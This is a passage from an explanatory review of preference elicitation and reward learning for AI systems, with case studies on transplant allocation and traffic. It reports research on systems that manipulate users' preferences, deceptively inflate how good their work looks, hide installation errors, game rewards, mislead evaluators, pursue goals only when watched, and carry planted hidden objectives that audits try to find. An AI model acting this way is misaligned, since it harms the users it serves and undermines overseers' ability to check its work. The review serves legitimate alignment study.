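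Instability made people's answers harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues grouped participants by how steady their answers were and by how well the statistical models fitted to their answers agreed across sessions. A small neural network trained on some of one person's answers and tested on others had an error rate that was, on average, 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but it made more errors than the small network in every group. A better model could not remove all of these errors. If someone departs from their usual answer at random one time in five, no method can predict their answer to that question more than 80 per cent of the time.

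### What a changed answer can mean

A changed answer might reflect an error, a non-attitude, learning, or a real change of values. Each explanation implies a different pattern over many repeats and gives a developer different reasons to prefer one answer to another.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Answer to use |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Occasional departures from a usual answer, mostly in close cases | The usual one |
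| Non-attitude | Little regularity, even after one option improves | None |
| Learning | A lasting switch after the person finds out something relevant | The later one |
| Change of values | A lasting switch without any relevant new facts | Depends on what caused the change |

The rate of changed answers can't distinguish between these explanations, because it ignores order. Suppose a participant sees a case ten times and picks patient A six times and patient B four times. The rate is 40 per cent whether the four choices of B are scattered or all come at the end. If every order were equally likely, the chance of all four coming at the end would be one in 210, so that order would be good evidence of a lasting switch. Repeats within a session also help, because a person who gives two different answers within an hour has probably not changed their values in between.

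Keswani and colleagues found some evidence of lasting change. They trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In three of four comparisons, errors for the least stable group became significantly more frequent as more questions separated the test from the training. Random slips around fixed values would not produce this rise, but growing carelessness would, so the result doesn't prove that anyone's values changed.

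The evidence that this group kept revising the importance of each feature is weaker. The measure adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise. Errors also inflate it, because a model fitted to 60 careless answers will give somewhat different weights each time even if the person's values stay the same.

People who answered the repeated cases consistently tended to rely more heavily on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. These people may have been tired and started taking shortcuts, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers. Or they may have worked out through practice what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. The choices fit both explanations equally well.

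Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. This would help, although people sometimes give fluent reasons for choices they never made. A developer could also show a person both of their answers to the same case and ask which one they stand by. If the person immediately calls one a slip, it was probably an error. If they defend both, either the case is close or they judge it in two different ways. The third answer may not be better than the first two, particularly if people construct their preferences instead of discovering them.

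### When the system changes the preference

The kidney study had no AI system trying to win the participants' approval. Such a system may itself cause the changes in judgement that a developer is trying to interpret. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation mathematically.

Carroll and colleagues replace the usual single, fixed reward function with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for everything about a person that affects how they judge an outcome, including their preferences, beliefs and mood. Each action by the system can change θ as well as the outside world. They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Before anyone can say which policy is best, they have to decide whose judgement counts: the person's at the start, during the process or at the end. If s is the state of the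 world, a is the system's action and there are H steps, the three totals are:

- earlier preference: Σ R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)
- current preference: Σ R_θ_t(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)
- later preference: Σ R_θ_H(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially gives −100 to a day when the system shows them and 10 to a day when it does nothing. One day of exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives 100 to a day with the theories and −100 to a day without them. If the system then does nothing for a day, he returns to his original view. The table compares doing nothing throughout with showing the theories every day. No mixture of the two does better under any of the three objectives.

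| Preference used to score every day | Two days: do nothing | Two days: show it | Three days: do nothing | Three days: show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier (Bob at the start) | 20 | −200 | 30 | −300 |
| Current (Bob on each day) | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Later (Bob at the end) | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |

Over two days, showing Bob the material scores higher only under his later preference. Over three days, it also scores higher under his current preference, because two days of enthusiasm outweigh one day of disgust. In both cases the system scores more by changing Bob than by serving him as he was. It doesn't need any intention to manipulate him, because training favours whatever actions raise the total, including changing the person who gives the scores.

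Repeating the question would not expose the problem. After the first day, Bob would give the same answer, with perfect test–retest consistency, for as long as the system kept showing him the material.

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble these objectives. A recommender system that counts clicks as they happen is close to using the current preference. RLHF for language models can resemble using the later preference, because annotators judge a response after it has affected them, and flattery or a confident tone may have improved their opinion of it.

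Using the earlier preference removes the system's incentive to change how a person will judge later, but gives it an incentive to preserve the earlier preference. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he began to change his mind. Using the earlier preference can also make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

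Carroll and colleagues compare these three objectives with five others:

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Can still reward unwanted influence, and gives up on helping people improve on their natural development |
| Constrained real-time | By current preferences, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | May permit little except doing nothing |
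| Myopic | By the current preference, one step ahead | Some influence, such as clickbait, pays off immediately |
| Privileged | By one preference that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every preference the person could come to have rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which protects Bob because his original self objects to every day of exposure. But it would also forbid a great deal of useful help. They describe a personal trainer program for Diana, who is tired and doesn't want a nudge to exercise but will be glad of it once she has begun. The actions, their effects on her preferences and all the numbers are the same as in Bob's case. Most people would probably approve of the nudge and disapprove of the conspiracy theories, but any rule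 based only on the mathematics has to treat the two cases alike.

The mathematics may leave out what makes the cases different. For example, exposure may give Bob false beliefs, while exercise gives Diana accurate information about how she will feel. Carroll and colleagues agree that a fuller description could separate the cases, but doubt that designers could elicit every relevant fact in practice. Deciding which facts are relevant is also a moral judgement. Similarly, in the kidney study, a complete record of someone's changing choices would not show whether the choices had changed for a good reason.

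### Rules for how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper, propose that designers should make those moral judgements openly and turn them into limits on a system's influence. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, as in education. They also treat preferences as layered, from immediate wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values. The system would try to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, subject to five constraints:

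- **Inner coherence:** it should not cause lasting conflict between the layers, for example by feeding an immediate want at the expense of a commitment.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not, looking back, reject what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not move preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened without it.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
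- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Using several constraints has an advantage over relying on any single preference. After becoming a conspiracy theorist, Bob would endorse what the system had done, so reflective endorsement alone would not protect him. Carroll and colleagues found this weakness in scoring by the later preference. Epistemic integrity would protect him if the conspiracy theories were false, and bounded influence would protect him if the limit were tight enough, but Diana's nudge could satisfy both constraints.

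Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a starting point, and the one for bounded influence needs work. It takes the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline at each moment, Δ(t), and sets two limits:

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

They intend the first limit to control the speed of change, but it controls the total distance from the baseline. Suppose the warehouse manager's weight on speed would stay at 0.50 without the system, and δ is 0.05. The first limit allows the system to move the weight to 0.54, whether this takes a day or a year. Policy B is best only up to a weight of about 0.53, so this shift is enough to make the manager choose policy A, which has twice as many near misses.

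Averaging can also hide influence. If a system is equally likely to push the manager's weight down to 0.40 or up to 0.60, the expected weight stays at 0.50. If the designer represents the preference as a single number, the formula will show no influence, even though the manager is certain to end up with a different weight and a different policy.

Kanwal and Tran themselves raise the problem of choosing a baseline. Comparison with no intervention makes sense for preventing manipulation, but it would protect an addiction or a prejudice that a person already had. For teaching software, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline. They also leave open how large each limit should be, how to divide preferences into layers, and who counts as an authority on factual error. A company could therefore change its users a great deal while satisfying a loose version of the constraints.

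Finally, the system can't observe preferences directly, so it has to estimate them from the same unstable answers. If the manager's stated weights vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the system needs about 13 independent answers before a shift of 0.04 and 13 after it for the estimated shift to be twice its standard error. Even then, the manager's preferences might have shifted without the system, and nobody can observe whether they would have. A company could measure the system's average influence by withholding it from some randomly chosen users and comparing the groups, but this wouldn't show whether the system had changed any particular user.

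## When the person cannot see what the system did or learned

A respondent can have a settled preference, state it consistently, and still give a system the wrong objective because they are mistaken about what they are comparing. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but viewers thought it was holding the ball and approved. They were right to want the ball grasped. Repeating or rewording the question would probably not have exposed the error, because they would have approved the same clip again.

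Even a person who sees every outcome correctly can't see what a reward model has learned from their answers, or what goal a trained system is pursuing when it behaves well.

### Feedback based on partial observations

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns when the person sees only part of what happened. The person sees an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the events behind it. They then judge each option by the average value of the events they think possible. Software that assumes they saw everything credits this average to the events that really took place:

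G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′)

Here s is what happened and o is what the person saw of it. The person gives probability B(s′ | o) to each possible course of events s′, and would value it at G(s′). Training then maximises G_obs instead of G.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant has installed the programming language Python and can try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the installer reports only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt. The assistant can also request a detailed log, which proves that the installation worked, but the user would rather not see it. Suppose half of all attempts fail. The user values having both Python and NumPy at 6, having both with a detailed log at 5, having Python alone at 1, and seeing a failure at 0.

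| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent value to a trusting user | Apparent value to a suspicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to install NumPy with the default log | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Tries to install NumPy with the detailed log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

When the log doesn't mention NumPy, the trusting user thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it is installed, and the suspicious user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. Training on the trusting user's answers teaches the assistant to skip the installation, because that user will probably assume it succeeded, whereas an attempt might produce an error message. Training on the suspicious user's answers teaches the assistant to produce the detailed log.

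No fixed level of trust in a silent log would make the default installation look best, because when it succeeds it looks the same as skipping NumPy, and half the time it visibly fails. To rank it first, the user would have to trust a silent log after a real attempt and distrust it after a skipped one, which requires knowing what the log leaves out.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the assistant looks better by making the user overestimate it more, and overjustification when it gives up real value to stop the user underestimating it. They prove that if each course of events always produces the same observation, at least one of these must occur whenever RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly best instead of one that is. The proof assumes that people weigh their beliefs sensibly and err only as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic.

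### Modelling what the person believes

With an accurate model of how a user interprets a silent log, software could attribute the user's approval to what the user thought had happened. Lang and colleagues show that such a model is enough to recover the user's values in the NumPy example.

Even a perfect model of the user's beliefs is not enough in their other example, where the assistant can suppress error messages while installing CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the user's answers reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function could fit every answer while giving an enormous value to success with errors suppressed, as long as it gave success without suppression a value low enough to keep the average the same. An assistant trained on that reward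 would hide its failures. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

Lang and colleagues tested four settings with a simulated user whose beliefs were available to the software. The ordinary method failed in all four. The method that accounted for the user's beliefs found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still learned to hide errors.

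Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether the ball was grasped, because a real user does not assign a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer. In their model, a person's feedback is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the person believes the feature is present.

Suppose the warehouse manager sees only sealed parcels, assumes that one in ten contains something broken, and rates a delivery 10 points above no delivery. A manager who gives 10 points to a delivery and doesn't care about breakages would give that rating. So would one who gives 15 points to a delivery and subtracts 50 for a breakage, since 15 − (0.1 × 50) is 10. Rating more sealed parcels would not distinguish the two, but rating an opened parcel with a broken item inside would, because the first manager would still give it 10 points and the second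 would give it −35.

Lang and Forré prove more generally that feedback determines a person's values if the person's beliefs across all observations are varied enough to cover, in combination, every mix of features that can occur. They suggest building a belief model from the representations inside a large AI model, in the hope that a simple calculation could translate these into the features people use, but they have not tested this. A mistaken belief model would lead to a mistaken objective, although Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes do limited damage when the feedback leaves no ambiguity.

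### Robot behaviour judged from video

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small test of what people can tell from video. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of simulated robots and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. The table compares their ratings with each benchmark's own score for the same runs, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 means the ratings and the scores put the clips in the same order.

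| Benchmark | Clips | Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (simple jobs such as opening a drawer) | 79 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (basic movement and balance) | 41 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (physical care for a patient) | 70 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

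The raters overestimated the care robots. A robot arm would reach the patient and hold a plausible position, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching its target. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave lower marks than the benchmark did, and apparently they were right to. The robots earned reward by flailing forwards, and the researchers wrote two simple programs that earned about as much, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. The low correlation between the ratings and the benchmark's scores therefore partly reflects a fault in the benchmark, so the care tasks are better evidence that people can miss an outcome.

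One robot that had learned to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

This is a small study, and both raters were its authors. With five care tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.36 runs from 0 to 0.76. The raters were at least consistent. They gave the same completion rating on 84 per cent of 19 repeat showings, and their ratings correlated at 0.83 on the 24 clips they both saw. Those figures pool all the benchmarks, so they may not hold for the care tasks. Even if they do, two people watching through the same camera could easily agree and both be wrong.

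Replacing the raters with an AI model did not solve the problem. On high-scoring runs, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark's by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search that relied on this model would therefore be least reliable when choosing among its best candidates. The model also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the result. The researchers noticed this only when they looked at the clips themselves, and then produced new videos.

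### Showing measured and later consequences

The researchers recommend giving judges the information a task depends on, such as velocity when the task is about speed. A force reading beside the video would have shown that the robot hurt the patient. The robot scored poorly on Assistax's separate reward, which is based on human preferences.

Someone still has to know what to measure, because a force reading would not show that a patient was frightened. A displayed number may also distract people from the rest of the clip, since participants in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' delivery game followed numbers that nobody had told them to use.

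Other consequences appear only after the person has answered. *RLHS* (2025) describes a way to collect feedback in hindsight. A real or simulated customer acts on a chatbot's advice, for instance by buying a product, and an AI model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product meets the customer's needs. The evaluator, a person or another language model, gives feedback only after seeing this outcome. As far as the researchers know, companies normally train such chatbots on customers' satisfaction with the conversation itself, which can reward a chatbot for raising false hopes.

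An evaluator with hindsight should give a low rating to a chatbot that persuades a customer to make a bad purchase, provided the simulation shows that the purchase was bad. But if the simulation ends after a week, the evaluator won't learn that the product's battery fails after a year. Hindsight feedback also relies on the customer's later preferences, which the chatbot may have influenced.

Training on human approval may make errors harder for people to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF training, the models were hardly more accurate, but the evaluators' error rate rose from 41 to 48 per cent on answers from a model trained with general chat preferences, and from 31 to 46 per cent on programs.

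Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They argue that major bugs in the training set-up may explain much of the effect, and when they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

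### Reward models that learn a correlated feature

A reward model can fit every label and still learn the wrong thing, if some other feature always accompanies the one people care about. Suppose annotators want accurate answers, and in every training pair the more accurate answer is also the longer one. To keep the numbers simple, say that it leads by one unit on each. The reward model scores an answer as

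a × accuracy + b × length

If annotators choose the accurate answer 90 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when a + b is 2.2. The reward model could have a = 2.2 and b = 0, which rewards only accuracy, or a = 0.2 and b = 2, which mostly rewards length. Both rank every training pair correctly and fit the annotators' choices equally well. But when a long, inaccurate answer is compared with a short, accurate one, the first model gives the accurate answer a 90 per cent chance of winning and the second gives the inaccurate one an 86 per cent chance.

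More pairs of the same kind would not help, but pairs in which the shorter answer is the accurate one would. If annotators still chose the accurate answer 90 per cent of the time, a − b would have to equal 2.2. Since a + b also equals 2.2, b would be 0. However, the developer has to suspect that length is a problem before collecting such pairs.

An ordinary accuracy check may not reveal that a reward model has learned to judge answers by length, just as it may miss the effects of corrupted labels. If the accurate answer is the shorter one in only five of 100 test pairs, a reward model that always scores the longer answer higher will be 95 per cent accurate. Training a language model against that reward model is a much harsher test, because training searches for whatever scores highest. Wen and colleagues cite a language model that began to write longer, lower-quality answers when trained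 against a reward model learned from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem with demonstrations instead of comparisons. In its example, a person guides a robot arm carrying a coffee mug along a path that bends around a laptop and passes close to someone. The person guiding it might want the robot to avoid the laptop, stay near people, do both, or just move in curves.

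In their method, the person also gives a short instruction. If the instruction is "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training then randomly changes the irrelevant numbers and penalises the reward model if its score changes. If the person says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one to infer what the person was avoiding. Hwang and colleagues report that the method performs up to 15 per cent better than earlier language-guided methods and needs as little as about a fifth of the data.

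The person may care about more than they mention. Someone who asks the robot to avoid the laptop presumably also wants the mug kept upright. If the language model marks the mug's angle as irrelevant, the reward model will learn to ignore spills.

### Reading a reward model

Developers can also build a reward model from parts people can read. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four readable features to reward models trained on a public dataset of chatbot answers: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses the request, and how similar it is to the prompt. All ten language models they tested scored below 0.74 without these features, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best reached 0.84 with them. Each feature had a weak effect by itself, but combinations influenced the scores.

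Readable features don't make the whole reward model readable. Oprea and Bâra's score has three parts:

score = (text) + (readable features) + (interactions between the two)

A weight of zero on length would not show that length was irrelevant. The interactions could still make length matter for some answers, and the part that reads the text could detect length by itself. A developer could test this by padding an answer with empty phrases and checking whether its score rises. The better test results show only that the reward model predicts annotators' judgments more accurately, including their mistaken ones.

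*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten finished, publicly available reward models by having them score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" (a token is a word or part of one). The rankings differed noticeably, even among models trained for similar purposes. The models also overvalued common words, and their rankings depended on how the question was framed.

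A framing effect in a reward model might come from the annotators, but it might equally come from the language model that developers started with. The method is also limited because researchers can check every one-token answer but not every paragraph, and a reward model may treat a paragraph quite differently from a word.

### Behaviour that fits several goals

Even a correct reward function does not determine what the trained system will pursue. Modern AI systems are largely opaque, so nobody can read their learned objective directly from their internal workings. People usually infer it from behaviour, but the same good behaviour can fit several goals.

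Suppose engineers train the warehouse robot in a building where the loading dock is at the north end, under a green lamp. The manager watches 500 runs and approves all of them. The table shows where the robot would go under four possible goals.

| Possible goal | Training runs | Dock and lamp both moved south | Only the lamp moved south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dock | North | South | North |
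| Reach the north end | North | North | North |
| Reach the green lamp | North | South | South |
| Reach the dock if someone is watching | North | South | North |

The 500 approvals fit every goal in the table. Another 500 from the same building wouldn't narrow the list, but two well-chosen tests would rule out the north end and the lamp. Choosing tests this way is the best use of a small testing budget, though it works only for goals that someone has thought of. A system with the fourth goal would pass both tests because the manager is there watching. A hidden camera might expose that goal, but someone would have to suspect it first.

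The possible goals may also differ in situations that the manager has never considered. If the dock is blocked, for example, one version of the robot might wait, while another might leave the parcel on the nearest clear patch of floor. The manager may form a preference only when asked, and that preference could depend on how the engineers describe the two options.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. Placing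 the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels made this much less common.

In another experiment, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It tended to choose the gem. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because nothing in the training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

The reward function can be correct in such cases. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it could learn during training by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and kept losing points. These were small agents in simple games, so the experiments show that the problem can occur but don't measure how common it is in current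 systems.

### Audits for hidden objectives

An audit looks for a system's objective without starting from a short list of candidates. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective that the researchers had planted. They trained a language model on documents describing supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those quirks. The model also exploited quirks that the documents described but the second stage of training had left out, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of habits.

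Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. The successful teams had an advantage that auditors may lack in practice, because the training data contained documents describing the quirks that the model exploited. All four teams also knew that there was something to find.

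*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to 56 language models, each with one of 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country. The models do not admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator searched for it with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only exchange messages with the model, especially those that use other AI models to write a wide variety of prompts. Tools for inspecting the model's internal workings sometimes helped, but some tools that produced useful evidence in separate tests did not make the investigator more successful. The investigator also found behaviours more easily when the researchers had planted them with documents than with examples of the behaviour.

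Both studies can measure success only because the researchers know what they planted. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary system can't tell whether it has no hidden objective or the tools missed one.

Methods that work on planted flaws may also fail on flaws that arise by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly detected a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared, but it did no better than chance on programs from the team's own RLHF-trained model. The training set-up is disputed, which weakens this as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but the probe still missed errors that nobody had planted.

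Auditors can also read the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. If the robot's model wrote "the lamp has moved, so I should follow it", auditors could spot its mistaken goal before anyone moved the dock. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor, so auditors may not be able to rely on written reasoning. They would then have to move the lamp and see where the robot went.

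## Cases in which elicited preferences shaped a policy or a product

People's answers have set objectives for allocating donor hearts, regulating traffic and training a chatbot. The heart policy has run only in simulation, and the traffic study ended once two experts had each picked a setting. These two cases show more about how elicitation works with real respondents than about what the chosen objectives do in practice. The chatbot's developer released its update to the public and withdrew it within days.

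### Heart transplants in the United States

The United States is reviewing how it allocates donor hearts. One option is a points system that scores each patient on attributes such as medical urgency and distance from the donor. To set the weights for such systems, officials ask volunteers which of two attributes matters more, all else being equal. The laboratory work showed that people asked this kind of question tend to judge how important an attribute is in general and take too little account of its range of values.

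Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They argue that asking which patient should come first confuses means with ends. Someone might put the sickest patients first in the belief that this saves the most lives, and a simulation might show that it doesn't. They instead had participants compare whole policies by six results. In one question, option B gained 0.7 more years of life per donor heart than option A and had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But it meant, each year, 95 fewer transplants within a year of listing and 55 fewer for people from poor areas. Participants could pick either option or answer "too close to call".

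This approach also leaves out how a policy treats individual patients. Two policies with the same six totals could treat them very differently. For instance, one might repeatedly pass over someone who had waited for years, and participants had no way to object to that.

The software modeled each person's judgment of a policy as a weighted sum of the six results and searched for the weights in two phases. The first phase used the discarding rule that Shi and Knox describe, with a small allowance for error. The software discarded a set of weights only if an answer contradicted it by more than 0.01 on the study's scale.

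Discarding works quickly at first but can stall, so after at most 30 questions the software switched to a second phase. It scaled the options so that the squares of their six scores added up to 1. Among such options, a person's favourite has scores in the same proportions as their weights. If the weights on two goals are 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the favourite scores 0.6 on the first goal and 0.8 on the second, for a total of (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 1. Swapping the two scores gives only 0.96. The software could therefore find the weights by finding the favourite. It began with millions of candidates and removed those that the first phase had ruled out. It then asked the person more pairwise questions to rank a small random sample, and removed every candidate that this ranking ruled out. It repeated this until few enough remained to compare directly.

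If the answers contain no errors, the final weights are guaranteed to be within 0.05 of the true weights. In simulations with errors of up to 0.1 in each comparison, Zilberstein and colleagues could report only that the distance stayed below 0.35, seven times the 0.05 target.

They shared the survey with academic communities, and 26 people finished it, answering 40 questions on average. Another 22 gave up, typically within the first ten questions. More than half of those who finished had doctorates. The published breakdown covers their age, education, ethnicity and region, but not whether any had experience of transplants. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that 26 is about the number of large transplant centres in the country, but that is not evidence that the participants' values resemble those of patients.

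Each participant then answered ten more random questions to test the fitted weights. The weights predicted 76 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent excluding the "too close to call" answers. Some of the misses may reflect participants' inconsistency, given how often people changed their answers in the kidney study. Zilberstein and colleagues report 94 per cent accuracy if wrong predictions count as right when the two options' scores differ by no more than 0.1. That margin is generous, because the policy they eventually trained beat a much simpler one by only 0.011.

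Thirteen participants explained at least one answer in writing. The researchers gave language models these explanations and each person's earlier answers, to test whether the models could predict that person's ten later answers better than the weighted sum. The weighted sum got 82 per cent right for these participants, and the best of nine language-model set-ups got 79 per cent. Zilberstein and colleagues take this as support for the weighted sum. But the difference is four answers out of 130, and the language models may have been poor at using the explanations. A participant might have written that no gain in efficiency could justify fewer transplants for poor patients. No weighted sum can express that rule, and ten random questions might never have tested it.

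### The policy that the weights produced

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights. Years of life gained received the largest weight, 0.37, followed by survival on the waiting list, at 0.28. They then worked out the best allocations for the first three months of 2019 using knowledge of later events, and trained a neural network to reproduce those allocations without that knowledge. The table shows how the resulting policy performed in a simulation of the rest of that year. The "life-years first" policy gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most from it, and uses no elicited weights.

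| Result | Current policy | Life-years first | Trained policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
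| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score under the elicited weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best score | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The score is based on the participants' own average weights. The 95 per cent therefore measures how well the researchers optimised for those weights, not whether they were the right objective. If a badly designed survey had led everyone to care mainly about distance, a policy trained on those answers might also have come close to the best possible score.

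The percentages also depend on where the scale starts. The study counted waiting-list survival from 50 per cent upwards. Counting from zero, with each percentage point worth the same as before, would add 0.28 to every score. The current policy would then reach 79 per cent of the best score and the trained policy 97 per cent, with no change in the policies or in anyone's preferences.

About nine-tenths of the trained policy's advantage over the current one comes from years of life gained. The life-years-first policy achieves most of this advantage without using elicited preferences. Equal weights on all six goals would also rank the trained policy first, the life-years-first policy second and the current policy last. The ranking is therefore not very sensitive to errors in the weights, but it also provides little evidence about whether they are accurate. The elicited weights probably mattered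 most in the choice between the two newer policies. Compared with the life-years-first policy, the trained policy gains about a tenth of a year of life less per donor but raises the transplant rate for patients from poor areas by five percentage points.

Participants had also compared options quite unlike any the policies could produce. Survival on the waiting list ranged from 50 to 100 per cent in the study, but all four simulated results fell between 87.3 and 87.6 per cent, so it had almost no influence despite having the second-largest weight. Zilberstein and colleagues chose hypothetical options so that the weights would still apply if medicine or the supply of hearts changed. As with EARS, that works only if the same weights hold for possible and impossible outcomes.

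Another check would have been to convert the weights into plain units and ask participants whether they accepted the implied trade-off. Given the yearly totals participants saw on screen, the average weights imply that preventing one death on the waiting list is worth about 18 years of life gained by transplant recipients. Participants could also have compared the policies' simulated results, without labels, and said which policy they would keep.

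### Traffic regulation in Amsterdam

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, showed people only achievable options because they feared that impossible ones would waste time and raise unrealistic hopes. Working with the city of Amsterdam, they simulated two hours of rush-hour traffic in one of its busiest areas under 256 settings. Each setting had 11 results, which covered delays and queues for different directions and kinds of traffic. The experts chose among the 75 settings that were Pareto-efficient.

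Their software uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each option an estimated value and a margin of uncertainty. It assumes only that improving a result never makes an option worse overall, not that the overall value is a weighted sum. After each answer, it updates the estimates and picks the option with the best prospect of improving on the current favourite. In the pairwise version, the favourite stays on screen and the person compares it with the new option. In the ranking version, the person inserts the new option into a list of all the earlier ones, which they can rearrange. If they reverse an earlier judgement, the software keeps both answers and treats the conflict as noise.

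In simulations, ranking found better options than pairwise questions. The researchers then described an imaginary person's tastes to 50 online workers and asked them to choose between job offers on that person's behalf, with one minute for each method. This time, all the methods led to similarly good jobs. More people felt that the software understood them when they answered pairwise questions, even though those questions did not lead to better jobs. Ranking was still the most popular method.

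Two traffic experts from the city then used both versions to look for the setting they thought best, and stopped when they were satisfied.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First method | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise | 22 questions, 4 min 6 s | 20 questions, 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking | 8 questions, 1 min 43 s | 12 questions, 6 min 14 s |

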